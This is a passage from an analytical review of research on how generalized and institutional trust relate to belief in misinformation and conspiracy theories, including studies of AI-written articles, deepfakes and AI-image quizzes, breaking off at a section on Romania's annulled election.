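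A correlation of −0.23 is modest. If trust and conspiracy belief both follow a bell curve, about 57% of the less trusting half would have above-average conspiracy belief, compared with 43% of the more trusting half. Part of the correlation arises because the two questions partly measure the same attitude. Someone who thinks that her government invented the pandemic can hardly say that she trusts it. Almost all the studies were observational, so they can't show whether distrust led people to conspiracy theories or the other way round. About half the estimates came from Europe and none from Africa.

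Devine and colleagues think of trust as a shortcut that people use when they can't check a policy for themselves. Its effect therefore depends on what the trusted person tells them. For example, Americans who trusted President Trump believed more conspiracy theories than other Americans and were less willing to be vaccinated or follow the rules. O'Neill and Norris warn about this danger.

To find out whether distrust comes before belief, researchers have to question the same people more than once. *Mistrust, Disinforming News, and Vote Choice* (Zimmermann and Kohring, 2020) surveyed 989 Germans three times around the federal election of September 2017. Over the three surveys, respondents rated 19 false headlines that fact-checkers had found circulating online, such as a claim that the EU would abolish cash in 2018. Trust in the news media correlated with belief in these stories at −0.22 to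 −0.37, and trust in politics at −0.19 to −0.33, depending on which surveys are compared. These correlations come from *Perceived Exposure to Misinformation and Trust in Institutions in Four Countries* (Boulianne and Humprecht, 2023), which used the original data.

Zimmermann and Kohring then tested whether trust in the first survey predicted belief in false stories in the third, about two months later. They controlled for each person's initial belief in false stories, age, education, political views and news habits. The links weakened to −0.11 for media trust and −0.13 for trust in politics, but didn't disappear. For both kinds of trust, one more point on a seven-point scale went with about 0.08 less belief on a scale from 0 to 4. A person with the lowest possible trust would therefore score only about half a point higher on belief than a person with the highest (0.08 × 6 = 0.48).

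The timing suggests that distrust comes first, although a third factor, such as anger about refugees, could have caused both the distrust and the belief in false stories. The headlines also suited people who already distrusted politics, since nearly all had a right-wing slant and several attacked politicians or the EU. False stories that flattered the government might have produced the opposite result.

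Belief in these stories was also associated with changes in voting. Among people who had planned to vote for the Christian Democrats, the main governing party, those who scored one point higher on belief were 30 percentage points less likely to vote for it. Some of them may have believed the stories because they were already leaving the party.

The survey also gives a reason to doubt people's reports of their own exposure. Respondents said they had already seen 11.5% of the false headlines and 10.9% of a second set, which the researchers had invented and never circulated. Most of the reported exposure was probably false memory. The main test of the resilience framework relied on this kind of self-report.

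The German result may not apply everywhere. Boulianne and Humprecht also list nine correlations from a three-year study in Chile, where researchers asked about media trust and seven false stories. The correlations ranged from −0.04 to −0.14, and six were not statistically significant.

### Trust in strangers

In *Predicting Misinformation Beliefs Across Four Countries* (2024), Gundersen, van der Linden and colleagues measured generalized and institutional trust in the same people. They surveyed 2,140 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Poland and Germany in summer 2021. Participants rated the reliability of statements about COVID-19 from 1 to 6. Five of the statements were false, including claims that gargling salt water reduces the risk of infection and that 5G networks make people more susceptible to the virus.

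People with more generalized trust believed the false statements more in all four countries, even after the researchers allowed for age, education, politics and several personality traits. The researchers had expected people with less trust of either kind to believe more of the statements. Institutional trust made no clear difference overall. When the researchers looked at each institution separately, people who trusted the government and the mainstream media believed the false statements more, and people who trusted the health care system believed them less.

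The survey also measured conspiracy mentality, a general tendency to think that secret groups control events. The table gives the simple correlations across the four countries.

| | Generalized trust | Institutional trust |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy mentality | −0.22 | −0.33 |
| Belief in false COVID-19 statements | 0.11 | 0.04 (not significant) |

Trusting people were less inclined to suspect plots, which agrees with the meta-analysis, but they were no better at rejecting false statements. This may be because three of the five statements were health tips that contained no accusations. A well-meaning friend might pass on a tip about gargling, for example, and distrusting the government gives people no reason to believe it. The survey can't confirm this explanation, because people who believed one of the five statements tended to believe the others.

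Gundersen and colleagues suggest that the standard question about trust in "most people" picks up naivety. Earlier studies that found the opposite result often asked about trust in neighbours or relatives, which is closer to particularized trust. The people with high trust in Yamagishi's research were not naive, but they were judging people they had met.

The result is also fragile, because a few careless answers could affect a correlation as small as 0.11. Most people rejected the false statements, and the average rating was only 1.94 out of 6, so people who answered carelessly would look as if they believed them. The researchers removed anyone who failed both attention checks but kept people who failed only one.

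### Do distrustful people also doubt true claims?

A person who believes few false claims may believe few claims of any kind. The suspicious reader in the earlier example believed fewer falsehoods than the trusting reader, but both had the same discernment. Researchers must show people both true and false claims to measure discernment, and most of the studies above can't measure it properly. Zimmermann and Kohring included true headlines only as a distraction. Gundersen and colleagues used two clearly true statements, but people's answers to them were too loosely related to combine into one score.

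Quite different characteristics predicted belief in the true statements, so the trusting participants don't seem to have been agreeing with everything. If so, they were slightly worse than other people at telling true statements from false ones, but two statements are too few to be sure.

The clearest result on discernment comes from *Trust in a Digital World*, which reports an online experiment with 1,117 people in Germany early in the pandemic. Participants with low trust in the media rated both subtly distorted and completely invented reports as more credible than accurate ones. General suspicion can't explain this, because it would lower ratings of accurate and false reports alike.

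People who distrust the media may have preferred the false reports because the accurate ones agreed with outlets they had already rejected. Rejecting reports for that reason leads to mistakes in Germany, where the main outlets are mostly reliable, but could sometimes lead people to the truth in a country with heavy media capture. Boulianne and Humprecht cite another German experiment, by Bauer and Clemm von Hohenberg, in which distrust of the mainstream media also increased belief in false information. The evidence that media distrust makes people worse at telling true reports from false ones therefore relies heavily on Germany. Arechar and colleagues did use both true and false headlines in 16 countries, but their experiment was mainly about countermeasures.

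### Differences between six countries

The same kind of trust can also have different effects in different countries. Humprecht, Esser and colleagues studied willingness to share false stories in Belgium, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Extreme political views made people more willing in some countries, and low education did so in others. Heavy social media use, alternative news use and support for populist parties were linked to willingness across countries.

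In a survey in April and May 2020, 7,006 social media users in the same six countries saw three false posts and said how likely they would be to like, share or comment on them. One post called the coronavirus a bioweapon, another accused the media of hiding violence in refugee camps, and the third accused environmentalists of leaving rubbish in parks after their protests. People who trusted politicians in the government were less willing to spread the posts in France and Switzerland, but more willing in the United Kingdom and the United States. This trust made no clear difference in Belgium or Germany.

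Party politics probably explains the contrast. The posts on refugees and environmentalists appealed mainly to the right, and conservatives governed Britain and the United States at the time. British voters who liked such posts were also more likely to trust the ministers in office. A survey under a left-wing government might have found the reverse, even if people were just as easily deceived.

Trust in the news media in general was linked to willingness to spread the posts only in Belgium, where people with more trust were less willing. The most consistent result was for trust in news on social media. People with more of it were more willing to spread the posts in all six countries, with standardised effects from 0.13 in Germany to 0.40 in the United Kingdom. These answers show whether people would spread the posts, not whether they believed them. Someone who comments on a post to call it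 a lie counts as spreading it, and may help others to see it.

### Is it reasonable to suspect plots where officials are corrupt?

In *There are higher levels of conspiracy beliefs in more corrupt countries*, Alper analysed four sets of surveys, each covering 21 to 25 countries. In all four, people in more corrupt countries believed more conspiracy theories. The link remained when he combined the results and allowed for other differences between the countries.

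In two of the four sets, people with less education were more likely to believe conspiracy theories, but only in countries with little corruption. The other two sets didn't show this pattern, so it's uncertain. If it is real, education may make people doubt conspiracy theories only where officials seldom conspire. Other research has linked conspiracy beliefs with right-wing views, but *Suspecting Foul Play When It Is Objectively There* (Alper and Imhoff, 2023) found that, across 23 countries, left and right differed less in conspiracy thinking where corruption was high. Both results fit the idea that suspicion is more widespread where it is more often correct.

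Some of this suspicion is reasonable. A bribe is a secret agreement to break the rules, so a person who lives where bribes are common is right to think that secret agreements are common. But bribery in the customs service doesn't make it any more likely that 5G masts spread a virus. Suppose she hears ten accusations. Six concern bribes, and five of those are true. Four concern masts and microchips, and all four are false. She is right about five whether she believes all ten or rejects all ten. If she believes the six about bribes and rejects the rest, she is right about nine.

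Gundersen and colleagues found that people with a strong conspiracy mentality were more likely to believe false COVID-19 statements in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, but not in Poland. They point out that Poland was the most corrupt of the four countries and that fewer than 30% of Poles trusted their government, so Polish suspicion may have been more accurate. But it didn't protect Poles in general, who on average believed the false statements more than Germans or Britons did.

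Walter and Drochon found much less evidence that the country matters. In their survey of 11,523 people in nine countries in Europe and America, where people lived had hardly any effect on conspiracy thinking, though it was more common among those who distrusted public officials. Nine countries may have been too few, or too alike, to show an effect of corruption. Corruption may also work mainly by making more people distrust officials, in which case the country would have little further effect once researchers accounted for each person's distrust.

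### Why country averages can mislead

The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. The table shows how individual and group-level patterns can differ, using two hypothetical countries with 1,000 adults each.

| | People who trust strangers | Believers among them | People who don't | Believers among them | All believers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country C | 700 | 84 (12%) | 300 | 24 (8%) | 108 |
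| Country D | 100 | 32 (32%) | 900 | 252 (28%) | 284 |

Country C has far more people who trust strangers and far fewer who believe the false claim. But within each country, people who trust strangers are 4 percentage points more likely to believe it. Something else, perhaps better schools, keeps belief low in Country C. If Country D raised the number of trusting people to 700 and nothing else changed, it would have 224 + 84 = 308 believers, 24 more than before.

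The four countries in the survey by Gundersen and colleagues nearly fit this pattern. The next table compares each country's average rating of the false statements with its figure for trust in others from the Open Society Institute – Sofia.

| | Trust in others (%) | Average belief in false statements (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 41.6 | 1.53 |
| United Kingdom | 40.2 | 1.77 |
| United States | 37.0 | 2.27 |
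| Poland | 24.1 | 2.19 |

Of the four countries, the two with the most trust had the least false belief, but within each country, trusting people believed more false claims than distrustful people did. Four countries are too few to establish a general rule, but they do show that a government can't use a ranking of countries to decide whether to worry about its trusting citizens or its distrustful ones.

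Trust and belief can also look connected because a third factor affects both, which is called confounding. In a hypothetical group of 20 countries, trust has no effect on belief. In the ten with a free press, 10% of people believe a false claim, and in the ten with a controlled press, 30% do. Eight of the free-press countries have high trust, but only two of the controlled-press countries do. Average belief is then (8 × 10 + 2 × 30) ÷ 10 = 14% in the high-trust countries and (2 × 10 + 8 × 30) ÷ 10 = 26% in the low-trust countries. Trust seems to lower belief by 12 points, but the whole difference is due to the press.

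A researcher can solve this problem by comparing countries whose press is equally free, but Europe has few of them. The table ranks ten countries by trust in others and by their press freedom score from Reporters Without Borders, using figures from the annex to the Media Literacy Index.

| | Trust in others (%) | Trust rank | Press freedom score | Press rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 73.9 | 1 | 86.9 | 4 |
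| Norway | 72.1 | 2 | 92.3 | 1 |
| Netherlands | 57.0 | 3 | 88.6 | 3 |
| Germany | 41.6 | 4 | 83.9 | 6 |
| Estonia | 33.9 | 5 | 89.5 | 2 |
| Italy | 26.6 | 6 | 68.0 | 7 |
| Bulgaria | 17.1 | 7 | 60.8 | 9 |
| Portugal | 16.9 | 8 | 84.3 | 5 |
| Romania | 12.1 | 9 | 66.4 | 8 |
| Albania | 2.8 | 10 | 58.2 | 10 |

The rank correlation measures how closely the two orders agree. To calculate it, one takes the difference between each country's two ranks, squares it and adds up the results, which here come to 38. The correlation is then

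1 − (6 × 38) ÷ (10 × 99) = 0.77,

where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no connection. Estonia and Portugal do most to separate trust from press freedom, since each ranks three places higher for its press than for its trust. But Estonia's trust figure may be an estimate taken from another country, which makes Portugal the better test.

A more serious gap in the full list of 41 European societies is that none combines high trust in strangers with a heavily controlled press, so nobody can observe there what trust does without a free press. In 12 of them, more than 40% of people trust others, and the lowest press freedom score among these 12 is Spain's, at 77. Portugal, Latvia, Czechia and Lithuania have the opposite combination, with press scores above 80 and fewer than a third of people trusting others. Researchers could compare belief in the same false story in these four countries and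 in Denmark or Norway, but the countries also differ in wealth, language and history.

### Experiments with AI-written text

*Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (Song, Suau and colleagues, 2025) compared how much people believed AI-written and human-written articles. In June 2023, 801 people in Spain and 800 in the United Kingdom each read three short articles about false claims. The claims were that electric cars emit harmful radiation, that the COVID-19 vaccine had created a new blood type, and that the British government had adapted its citizen registry to the Cambridge Dictionary's new definitions of "woman" and "man". ChatGPT wrote half the articles and people wrote the rest. Readers believed the two sets about equally overall, which agrees with the earlier American experiment on propaganda.

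Participants with more trust in the news media believed the articles more. Each additional point of media trust was associated with 0.28 more points of belief, on a scale the paper gives as both 1 to 7 and 1 to 8. This doesn't establish that trusting people are easier for AI to deceive, because the analysis combines all eight versions of each article, and three of them argued *against* the false claim. Readers were right to believe the report headlined "Study dismisses electric cars as harmful to health", for example. The analysis therefore can't show how much of the extra belief was mistaken. The experiment also included no ordinary true stories, so it doesn't measure discernment.

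Spaniards believed the articles 0.37 points less than Britons did. Generalized trust probably doesn't explain this gap, because the Media Literacy Index reports almost the same level of trust in both countries, 41.0% in Spain and 40.2% in the United Kingdom. The gap is also small compared with differences within the two countries. Belief fell by about 0.04 points with each year of age, so an age difference of about nine years mattered as much as nationality. People on the far left believed the articles 1.69 points more than people in the centre did, and people on the far right 0.92 points more.

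People can't protect themselves by recognising AI-written text, whether they are trusting or not. Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023), in *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, had people in the United States, Germany and China judge whether a person or a machine had produced recordings, pictures and news articles. GPT-3 had written half the articles. Participants correctly identified whether a person or a machine had written an article 51.5% of the time in the United States, 54.5% in Germany and 52.5% in China, when guessing would give 50%. Newer models write better, so the task would probably be even harder now.

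Generalized trust affected people's answers, but it can't have made much difference to their overall accuracy with text. Each person judged 30 articles. If everybody had guessed, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about 9.1 percentage points, and the actual figures for the three countries were between 9.4 and 10.3. Trust may have affected how readily people assumed that the author was human, but making that assumption is different from believing a false claim, since an AI-written article can be accurate.

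Trust in strangers may matter more when AI is used to invent a person. In a study of LinkedIn cited by Frank and colleagues, Mink, Luo, Barbosa and others found that people with more generalized trust were more likely to accept friend requests from machine-generated profiles. People must accept such a request before they can see most of what a fake account posts, so high generalized trust could increase an operation's reach even if it had no effect on how many readers believed the posts.

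## Do false and AI-made content lower trust?

False content sometimes lowers trust, but the losses researchers have measured are small, and some kinds of trust go up. Americans who visited fake news sites later trusted the media less and Congress more. False claims of election fraud lowered confidence in elections. A quiz about AI images made German newspaper readers trust the news slightly less and read their newspaper slightly more. Most of this research concerns false information in general. Two of the experiments involve AI-made images or video, but none tests a covert influence operation.

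### Following the same people over time

People who already distrust journalists may be more likely to visit a fake news site, so the most useful surveys are again those that question the same people more than once.

For *Misinformation in action* (2020), Ognyanova, Lazer and colleagues surveyed 3,000 Americans shortly before and after the November 2018 midterm elections. Only 227 agreed to install a browser extension that recorded the websites they visited, and the results come from this group. The researchers counted people as exposed if they had visited at least one site on a list of fake news sources. After allowing for each person's earlier trust, party, education and news habits, the researchers found that exposed people had 5% less trust in the mass media, whatever their politics. But they also had 4% more trust in political institutions overall, and 8% more in Congress.

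Party politics probably explains the increase in political trust. Most of the fake news sites leaned far to the right, and Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress. One popular story was about Democrats trying to discourage gun owners from voting. Moderates and conservatives who visited these sites had more trust in political institutions afterwards, while strong liberals had less. If trust in politics mostly reflects whether one's own side is in power, the losses may also reverse when power changes hands.

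Ognyanova and colleagues tested whether right-leaning news in general had the same effect. Legitimate right-leaning news wasn't associated with lower trust in the media, and controlling for visits to Fox News and Breitbart didn't change the results. This strengthens the case that fabricated news itself lowers trust, but some people may have sought out fake sites because they were already losing trust in the media that month.

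The sample was also small. The researchers calculated that it could reliably detect only effects with an *f*² of at least 0.04, where *f*² is the variation that exposure explains divided by the variation left unexplained. This is a correlation of √(0.04 ÷ 1.04), or about 0.20. The study would usually miss weaker effects, and when a small study does find a weak effect, its estimate tends to be too large.

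Stubenvoll, Heiss and Matthes (2021, *Media Trust Under Threat*) surveyed 559 social media users in Austria twice, about five weeks apart, before the national election of October 2017. They asked how often, on a seven-point scale from "never" to "very often", people had come across political information on social media that turned out to be wrong. Each additional point went with 0.08 points less trust in the news media in the second survey, also on a seven-point scale. This implies a gap of about half a point between people who answered "never" and those who answered "very often" (6 × 0.08 = 0.48).

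The Austrian result depended on how much people knew about politics. Respondents judged eight statements about the parties' positions. If *K* is the number they got right, each additional point of perceived exposure changed their media trust by about

−0.08 + 0.03(*K* − 4).

The effect was −0.20 for people who got no answers right and close to zero for those who got six or seven right. It was statistically clear only for people with fewer than three correct answers. Stubenvoll and colleagues suggest that people who know more about politics can better identify who is behind a falsehood, so they don't blame the media in general.

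Valenzuela, Halpern and Araneda (2021), in *A Downward Spiral?*, followed Chileans from 2017 to 2019. People who believed more dubious stories at the start trusted the news media slightly less later on, and people who started with less trust later believed more such stories. Both links were weak, and the researchers found no evidence that belief in dubious stories and distrust reinforced each other in a downward spiral. They concluded that misinformation does less damage to media trust than others had suggested.

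The German panel survey around the 2017 election points to the opposite order. Distrust at the start predicted later belief in false stories, but Boulianne and Humprecht note that such belief did not significantly predict later distrust of the media or politics. This better supports the view that low trust makes people vulnerable than the view that operations target trust. All four panels ended by 2019, before operators could use language models to produce large amounts of convincing text.

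### Why perceived exposure is a weak measure

In a larger study, Boulianne and Humprecht surveyed 12,359 people in Canada, France, the United Kingdom and the United States in autumn 2019 and February 2021, with new respondents the second time. They asked how often people had seen someone share misinformation on social media in the past month, and how much confidence they had in the national news media and the government to act in the public's interest.

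The results contain no evidence that perceived exposure to misinformation lowers trust. Its correlation with trust in the media was 0.04, and with trust in the government 0.07, after adjusting for age, sex, education and political interest. People who reported more misinformation were slightly more trusting, but a correlation of 0.07 accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation in trust. The correlation with trust in the government was highest among right-wing Americans, at 0.21 in 2019, when President Trump was in office, and was 0.09 in 2021, shortly after he lost the election.

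Boulianne and Humprecht suggest that two opposite processes may cancel out. People who trust their newspaper may report seeing less misinformation, perhaps because they spend less time with dubious sources. But seeing a lot of misinformation online may also lead people to value their newspaper more. A simple correlation between trust and perceived exposure could therefore be close to zero even if both processes are real.

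To separate the two, they relied on the finding that people who use Facebook more also report seeing more misinformation. If Facebook use affects trust in the news only through the misinformation people notice there, any difference in trust between heavy and light users must come from that misinformation. The model's figures imply that each step up a four-point scale of Facebook use raises perceived exposure by about 0.27 points and trust in the news by about 0.045. Dividing 0.045 by 0.27 gives an estimated increase in trust of about 0.17 points for each point of perceived exposure.

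The assumption about Facebook is the weak point, because people who see their local paper's posts there every day might come to like the paper more, and that alone could produce a difference of 0.045 on a five-point scale. Boulianne and Humprecht present the model cautiously because they are inferring a sequence of events from answers that people gave at one time.

Perceived exposure is also a poor guide to how much false content people see, because it depends on what they believe. Suppose three people each see five true posts and five false ones. The first believes everything and reports no misinformation, the second believes nothing and reports ten cases, and the third judges every post correctly and reports five. In interviews that Stubenvoll and colleagues cite, one person said that "fake news is news you don't believe".

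Stubenvoll and colleagues nevertheless defend perceived exposure as a measure for research on trust. They argue that people have reason to trust a source less only if they think it published something false, even if they are mistaken. If that is right, perceived exposure is a good way to test whether clumsy fakes lower trust among people who spot them, and the four-country survey counts against that idea. But *With time comes trust?* reports that Jones-Jang and colleagues found that Americans who thought they had seen more false information became more cynical about politics during the 2018 midterms. Perhaps noticing falsehoods harms opinions of politicians more than confidence in institutions, but nobody has tested the two together across several countries.

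### False claims of election fraud

Experiments avoid the problem of whether exposure or distrust came first, because the researcher decides at random who sees the false content. The clearest evidence of a loss of trust comes from *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections* (Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 4,283 Americans in the weeks after the 2018 midterms. One group saw non-political tweets, while others saw four or eight real tweets in which Republican politicians, including President Trump, made unfounded claims of fraud. The researchers combined answers to seven questions about the election, such as whether officials had counted the ballots fairly, into one measure of confidence.

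Four tweets lowered confidence by 0.147 standard deviations and eight lowered it by 0.168, but the difference between these effects was too small to distinguish from chance. If confidence follows a bell curve, about 56% of the people who saw four tweets had less confidence than the median person who saw none. Eight tweets lowered confidence by 0.27 standard deviations among Republicans and 0.34 among people who approved of Trump, but had no significant effect on Democrats. A fourth group saw four fact-checking tweets after the four claims, but the fact-checks did not measurably restore confidence.

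The loss was specific, since the tweets had almost no effect on support for democracy. People who saw them were also no more likely to think that someone could tamper with ballots, a claim the tweets had not made. Some Republicans may have expressed doubt out of party loyalty, without feeling it.

Evidence from outside the experiment was less clear. Trump made similar claims before the 2016 election, and Berlinski and colleagues cite a panel survey in which his supporters' confidence did not measurably change, while Democrats' confidence rose. Another survey found that confidence among Trump's supporters rose after he won. An election's result can evidently affect confidence more than a candidate's earlier claims about it.

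The tweets also came from famous politicians under their own names. An anonymous account would probably have less authority, unless a politician repeated its claim. Berlinski and colleagues mention an experiment that is closer to what a foreign operator could do. Albertson and Guiler told people that experts considered the 2016 election vulnerable to manipulation and fraud. This lowered people's confidence in the electoral system and made them less willing to accept the outcome. An operator who claims to have hacked an election might get a similar effect without changing any votes.

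### Deepfakes and claims that real evidence is fake

Vaccari and Chadwick ran an experiment to test whether an AI-made video lowers trust. They used a well-known deepfake in which an artificial Barack Obama insults Donald Trump before the comedian Jordan Peele appears and reveals the trick. They showed 2,005 British adults either a short clip of the insult, a longer clip, or the full video with the reveal, then asked whether Obama had ever used the insult.

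| What people saw | Said he had | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 4-second clip | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26-second clip | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full video with the reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% |

The clips didn't deceive more people than the full video did, but they made people 8.5 percentage points more likely to be unsure. Unsure people then reported less trust in news on social media, scoring 0.175 points lower on a four-point scale after allowing for their trust beforehand. The researchers multiplied the two effects (0.085 × 0.175) to estimate that this added uncertainty lowered trust by about 0.015 points on average. That is the same as 15 in every 1,000 people who saw a clip moving down one step, for example from "somewhat" to "a little".

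Even this figure may be too high. The researchers assigned the videos at random, but not the uncertainty, so people who felt unsure may have differed in other ways. The clips had no effect on trust apart from the one through uncertainty. Every group saw a video, so the reveal may have raised trust rather than the clips lowering it. Lower trust in news on social media is also not obviously a loss, since people who trusted that news more were more willing to spread false posts.

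Chesney and Citron predicted in *Deep Fakes* that guilty politicians would benefit from such doubts by calling real evidence fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested this in *The Liar’s Dividend*, using five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals, followed by an invented response from the politician. In some responses the politician said it was hard to know what was true any more, and in others he blamed his opponents. Both kinds of response raised his support, including among people from other parties. Williamson reports in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* that calling a story fake news also worked better than apologising or staying silent.

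These false denials largely failed when the evidence was a video, and they did not lower general trust in the media. So the liar's dividend exists, at least for written reports, but it harms accountability more than trust. Video evidence presumably held up in these experiments because people believed video is hard to forge, so it may give less protection as they get used to realistic AI fakes.

### AI images and the readers of a German newspaper

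*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected Munich newspaper, that measured what people did as well as what they said. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, 94% of them subscribers, took a short quiz. Half tried to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones. The other half saw similar pictures, all real, and had to say in which countries they were taken. The AI quiz was harder, with 28% of answers correct, compared with 88% on the other quiz.

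The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and lowered trust in news sources by about 0.05. An earlier version of the study, *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025), reported a fall in trust of 0.1. The table shows how the fall varied between sources.

| Source | Average trust without the AI quiz (0 to 3) | Change | Change as a share of average |
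|---|---|---|---|
| Süddeutsche Zeitung | 2.91 | −0.019 | −0.7% |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.023 | −0.8% |
| Bild (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.049 | −6% |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 | −6% |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 | −8% |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 | −12% |

Trust fell for every source, as Paul and Matthews would expect from their "firehose of falsehood" account. But it fell least, as a share of the average, for the sources that readers already trusted most, so these readers did not come to doubt all news equally.

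Over the next three days, people who had taken the AI quiz also visited the Süddeutsche Zeitung's pages 2.5% more often than the others. This difference shrank over the following weeks, but after five months they were about one percentage point more likely to still subscribe, which meant about a third fewer cancellations.

Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers want accurate information and compare how unreliable different sources are. Suppose the newspaper has an error level of 1 and a rival has 2. AI fakes add 1 to the rival's errors but only 0.3 to the newspaper's, because the newspaper has staff who can check pictures. The newspaper's error level rises to 1.3, so readers are right to trust it less. But the rival's rises to 3, which is about 2.3 times the newspaper's, up from twice, so the newspaper becomes more valuable relative to the rival.

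*How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* (Thorson, 2024) reports a similar split in two experiments. Seeing news coverage of misinformation made people trust news on social media less and print news more, and had no measurable effect on political trust. Together, these experiments are evidence against the idea that hearing about fakes makes people stop trusting good sources.

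The German quiz taught people about AI images but did not expose them to an influence operation, and nearly all the participants already paid for a newspaper they trusted. People who distrust every newspaper have no trusted one to turn to. Even within the sample, only heavy readers visited more often. The effect on trust may also have been temporary. A follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no remaining difference in trust or concern, though it used a different sample.

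### Which institutions have lost trust

Trust in most institutions isn't falling, which suggests that false content isn't destroying trust in general. Valgarðsson, Jennings and colleagues (2025) combined 3,377 surveys of more than five million people in 143 countries from 1958 to 2019, according to *Study Shows A Decline In Trust In Democracy Globally*. As PoliSciData summarises the results, trust in representative institutions such as parliaments and parties has generally declined in recent decades, while trust in the civil service, the legal system and the police has held steady or risen.

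Some countries are exceptions to these trends. Political trust has risen in Denmark, Ecuador, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, according to The News Minute's *Trust in politics is in long-term decline around the world*. Trust in the legal system has fallen in many countries in eastern Europe and Latin America, and more recently appears to have fallen in the United States.

This pattern suggests that people are reacting to politics specifically. In the University of Southampton's *Democracy in crisis* (2025), Jennings points out that support for democratic ideals remains high, and says that if citizens distrust how politicians practise democracy, the practice may need to change.

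A defender of the third view could reply that operators don't attack all institutions equally. Boulianne and Humprecht cite research showing that disinformation campaigns target politicians and political institutions more often than news outlets. Attacks on parliaments might therefore explain why trust has fallen in parliaments but not in the police. The surveys can't rule this out, but they go back to 1958, long before social media. They also end in 2019, so they can't show the effects of generative AI.

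### How much could influence operations explain?

No study has measured what share of any country's loss of trust comes from influence operations, but a rough calculation can show what a large share would require. In the Philippines, trust in the news fell from 38% to 28% in the year to early 2026. If trust follows a bell curve, that is a fall of about 0.28 standard deviations. The German AI quiz lowered trust in news sources by about 0.05 standard deviations. If an influence operation had the same effect on every adult in the Philippines, and the effect lasted, it would explain about 18% of the fall (0.05 ÷ 0.28). If it reached one adult in ten, it would explain less than 2%.

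A real campaign might lower trust more than a quiz does, especially if it lasted for months, but repeated exposure doesn't always add much. Berlinski and colleagues found that eight tweets alleging voter fraud did little more damage than four, except among people who approved of Trump. Most known AI campaigns also reached far fewer than one adult in ten.

Other causes have visibly moved trust. Repeated scandals over breaches of lockdown rules seriously harmed trust in the British government during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to research reviewed in *Have people 'had enough of experts'?* (Štětka, Brandao and colleagues, 2024). In South Korea, trust rose with active responses by central and local government. UN DESA (2024), the United Nations' economic and social department, considers inequality and economic uncertainty as explanations for the trends of the past two decades, and examines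 how trust relates to perceived corruption. The rise in Dutch trust in the government around the 2025 election was about two and a half times as large as the fall in the Philippines.

Štětka and colleagues also surveyed 5,000 people in Brazil, Poland, Serbia and the United States in late 2022. Populist attitudes, which set ordinary people against a corrupt elite, were the best predictor of distrust in political institutions in all four countries. Belief in false claims about COVID-19 was more strongly linked to distrust of scientists, doctors and health authorities. An operation that spreads medical falsehoods may therefore damage trust in expert institutions more than trust in parliaments. But this was a single survey, and people may have believed the false claims because they already distrusted doctors.

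Domestic politics also affected who lost trust. Populist voters were more likely to distrust health experts in Brazil and the United States, where presidents had attacked those experts during the pandemic, but they trusted health authorities more than other people did in Poland and Serbia, where leaders had supported strict health measures.

It may not be possible to divide the blame neatly. If a foreign operator invents a story and a member of parliament repeats it to millions, the damage might not have happened without both. In that case, preventing either would have prevented all of the damage, so each one's share would be 100% and the shares would add up to 200%.

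### Do people with less trust lose more of it?

The feedback model left open whether trust falls more where it is already low. None of these studies shows that it does, either for people or for countries. Most didn't test this, and those that tested something similar found little evidence of it.

Berlinski and colleagues found little sign that the effect of the fraud tweets depended on people's trust in the media or their inclination to believe in conspiracies. But their experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than about 0.25 standard deviations, which is more than the tweets' average effect. In the deepfake experiment, people with little trust in news on social media were no more likely than others to be unsure afterward.

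The other studies compared people by traits other than their starting trust. In Austria, the loss was larger among people who knew little about politics. They may also have trusted the media less, but Stubenvoll and colleagues didn't test whether starting trust made a difference. In the United States, strong liberals lost political trust while Republicans governed. They may have had less of it to begin with, which would fit the idea that people with little trust lose more. But the same people might have gained trust from the same sites under a Democratic government.

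Comparisons between countries are no more conclusive. Canada had the highest trust in the news media of the four countries Boulianne and Humprecht surveyed, and perceived exposure had no link with media trust there in either year. But the other three countries didn't show a loss of trust either, so Canada's result isn't evidence that high trust protected it.

*Not Who You Think* (Anspach and Carlson, 2024), an experiment with 1,079 Americans, provides the strongest hint that distrust matters. Seeing misinformation changed people's beliefs more if they had low trust in the mainstream media, were older or, surprisingly, had high information literacy. People with high trust in the government tended to hold mistaken beliefs even without seeing misinformation, so seeing it changed their beliefs little. These results concern false beliefs, and someone can believe a false story without becoming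 less trusting.

A proper test would need a very large sample. In the earlier model in which damage grows with distrust, a campaign lowers trust by 2 points in the high-trust society and 3 points in the low-trust society in its first year. Suppose researchers expose a random half of their participants in each society to the campaign, then ask everyone a yes-or-no question about trust. They would need about 75,000 people in each of the four groups, or 300,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 1-point difference between those losses. Berlinski and colleagues had 4,283 participants, and the German newspaper experiment had 17,199. Questioning the same people before and after would reduce the number needed, but the researchers would still have to recruit many people who distrust institutions, and such people may be the least willing to answer a survey.

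## How real operations fared in high-trust and low-trust countries

Nobody assigns influence operations to countries at random, so real cases can't replace the missing experiment. But they show things that surveys leave out, such as how a government responds and whether an election result changes. Romania, Moldova, Finland, Sweden and Taiwan differ widely in trust. For each country, it helps to ask who trusted whom, what the operators did, how much of the work AI did, what reach and effect anyone has measured, and how the state responded.

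### Romania's annulled election

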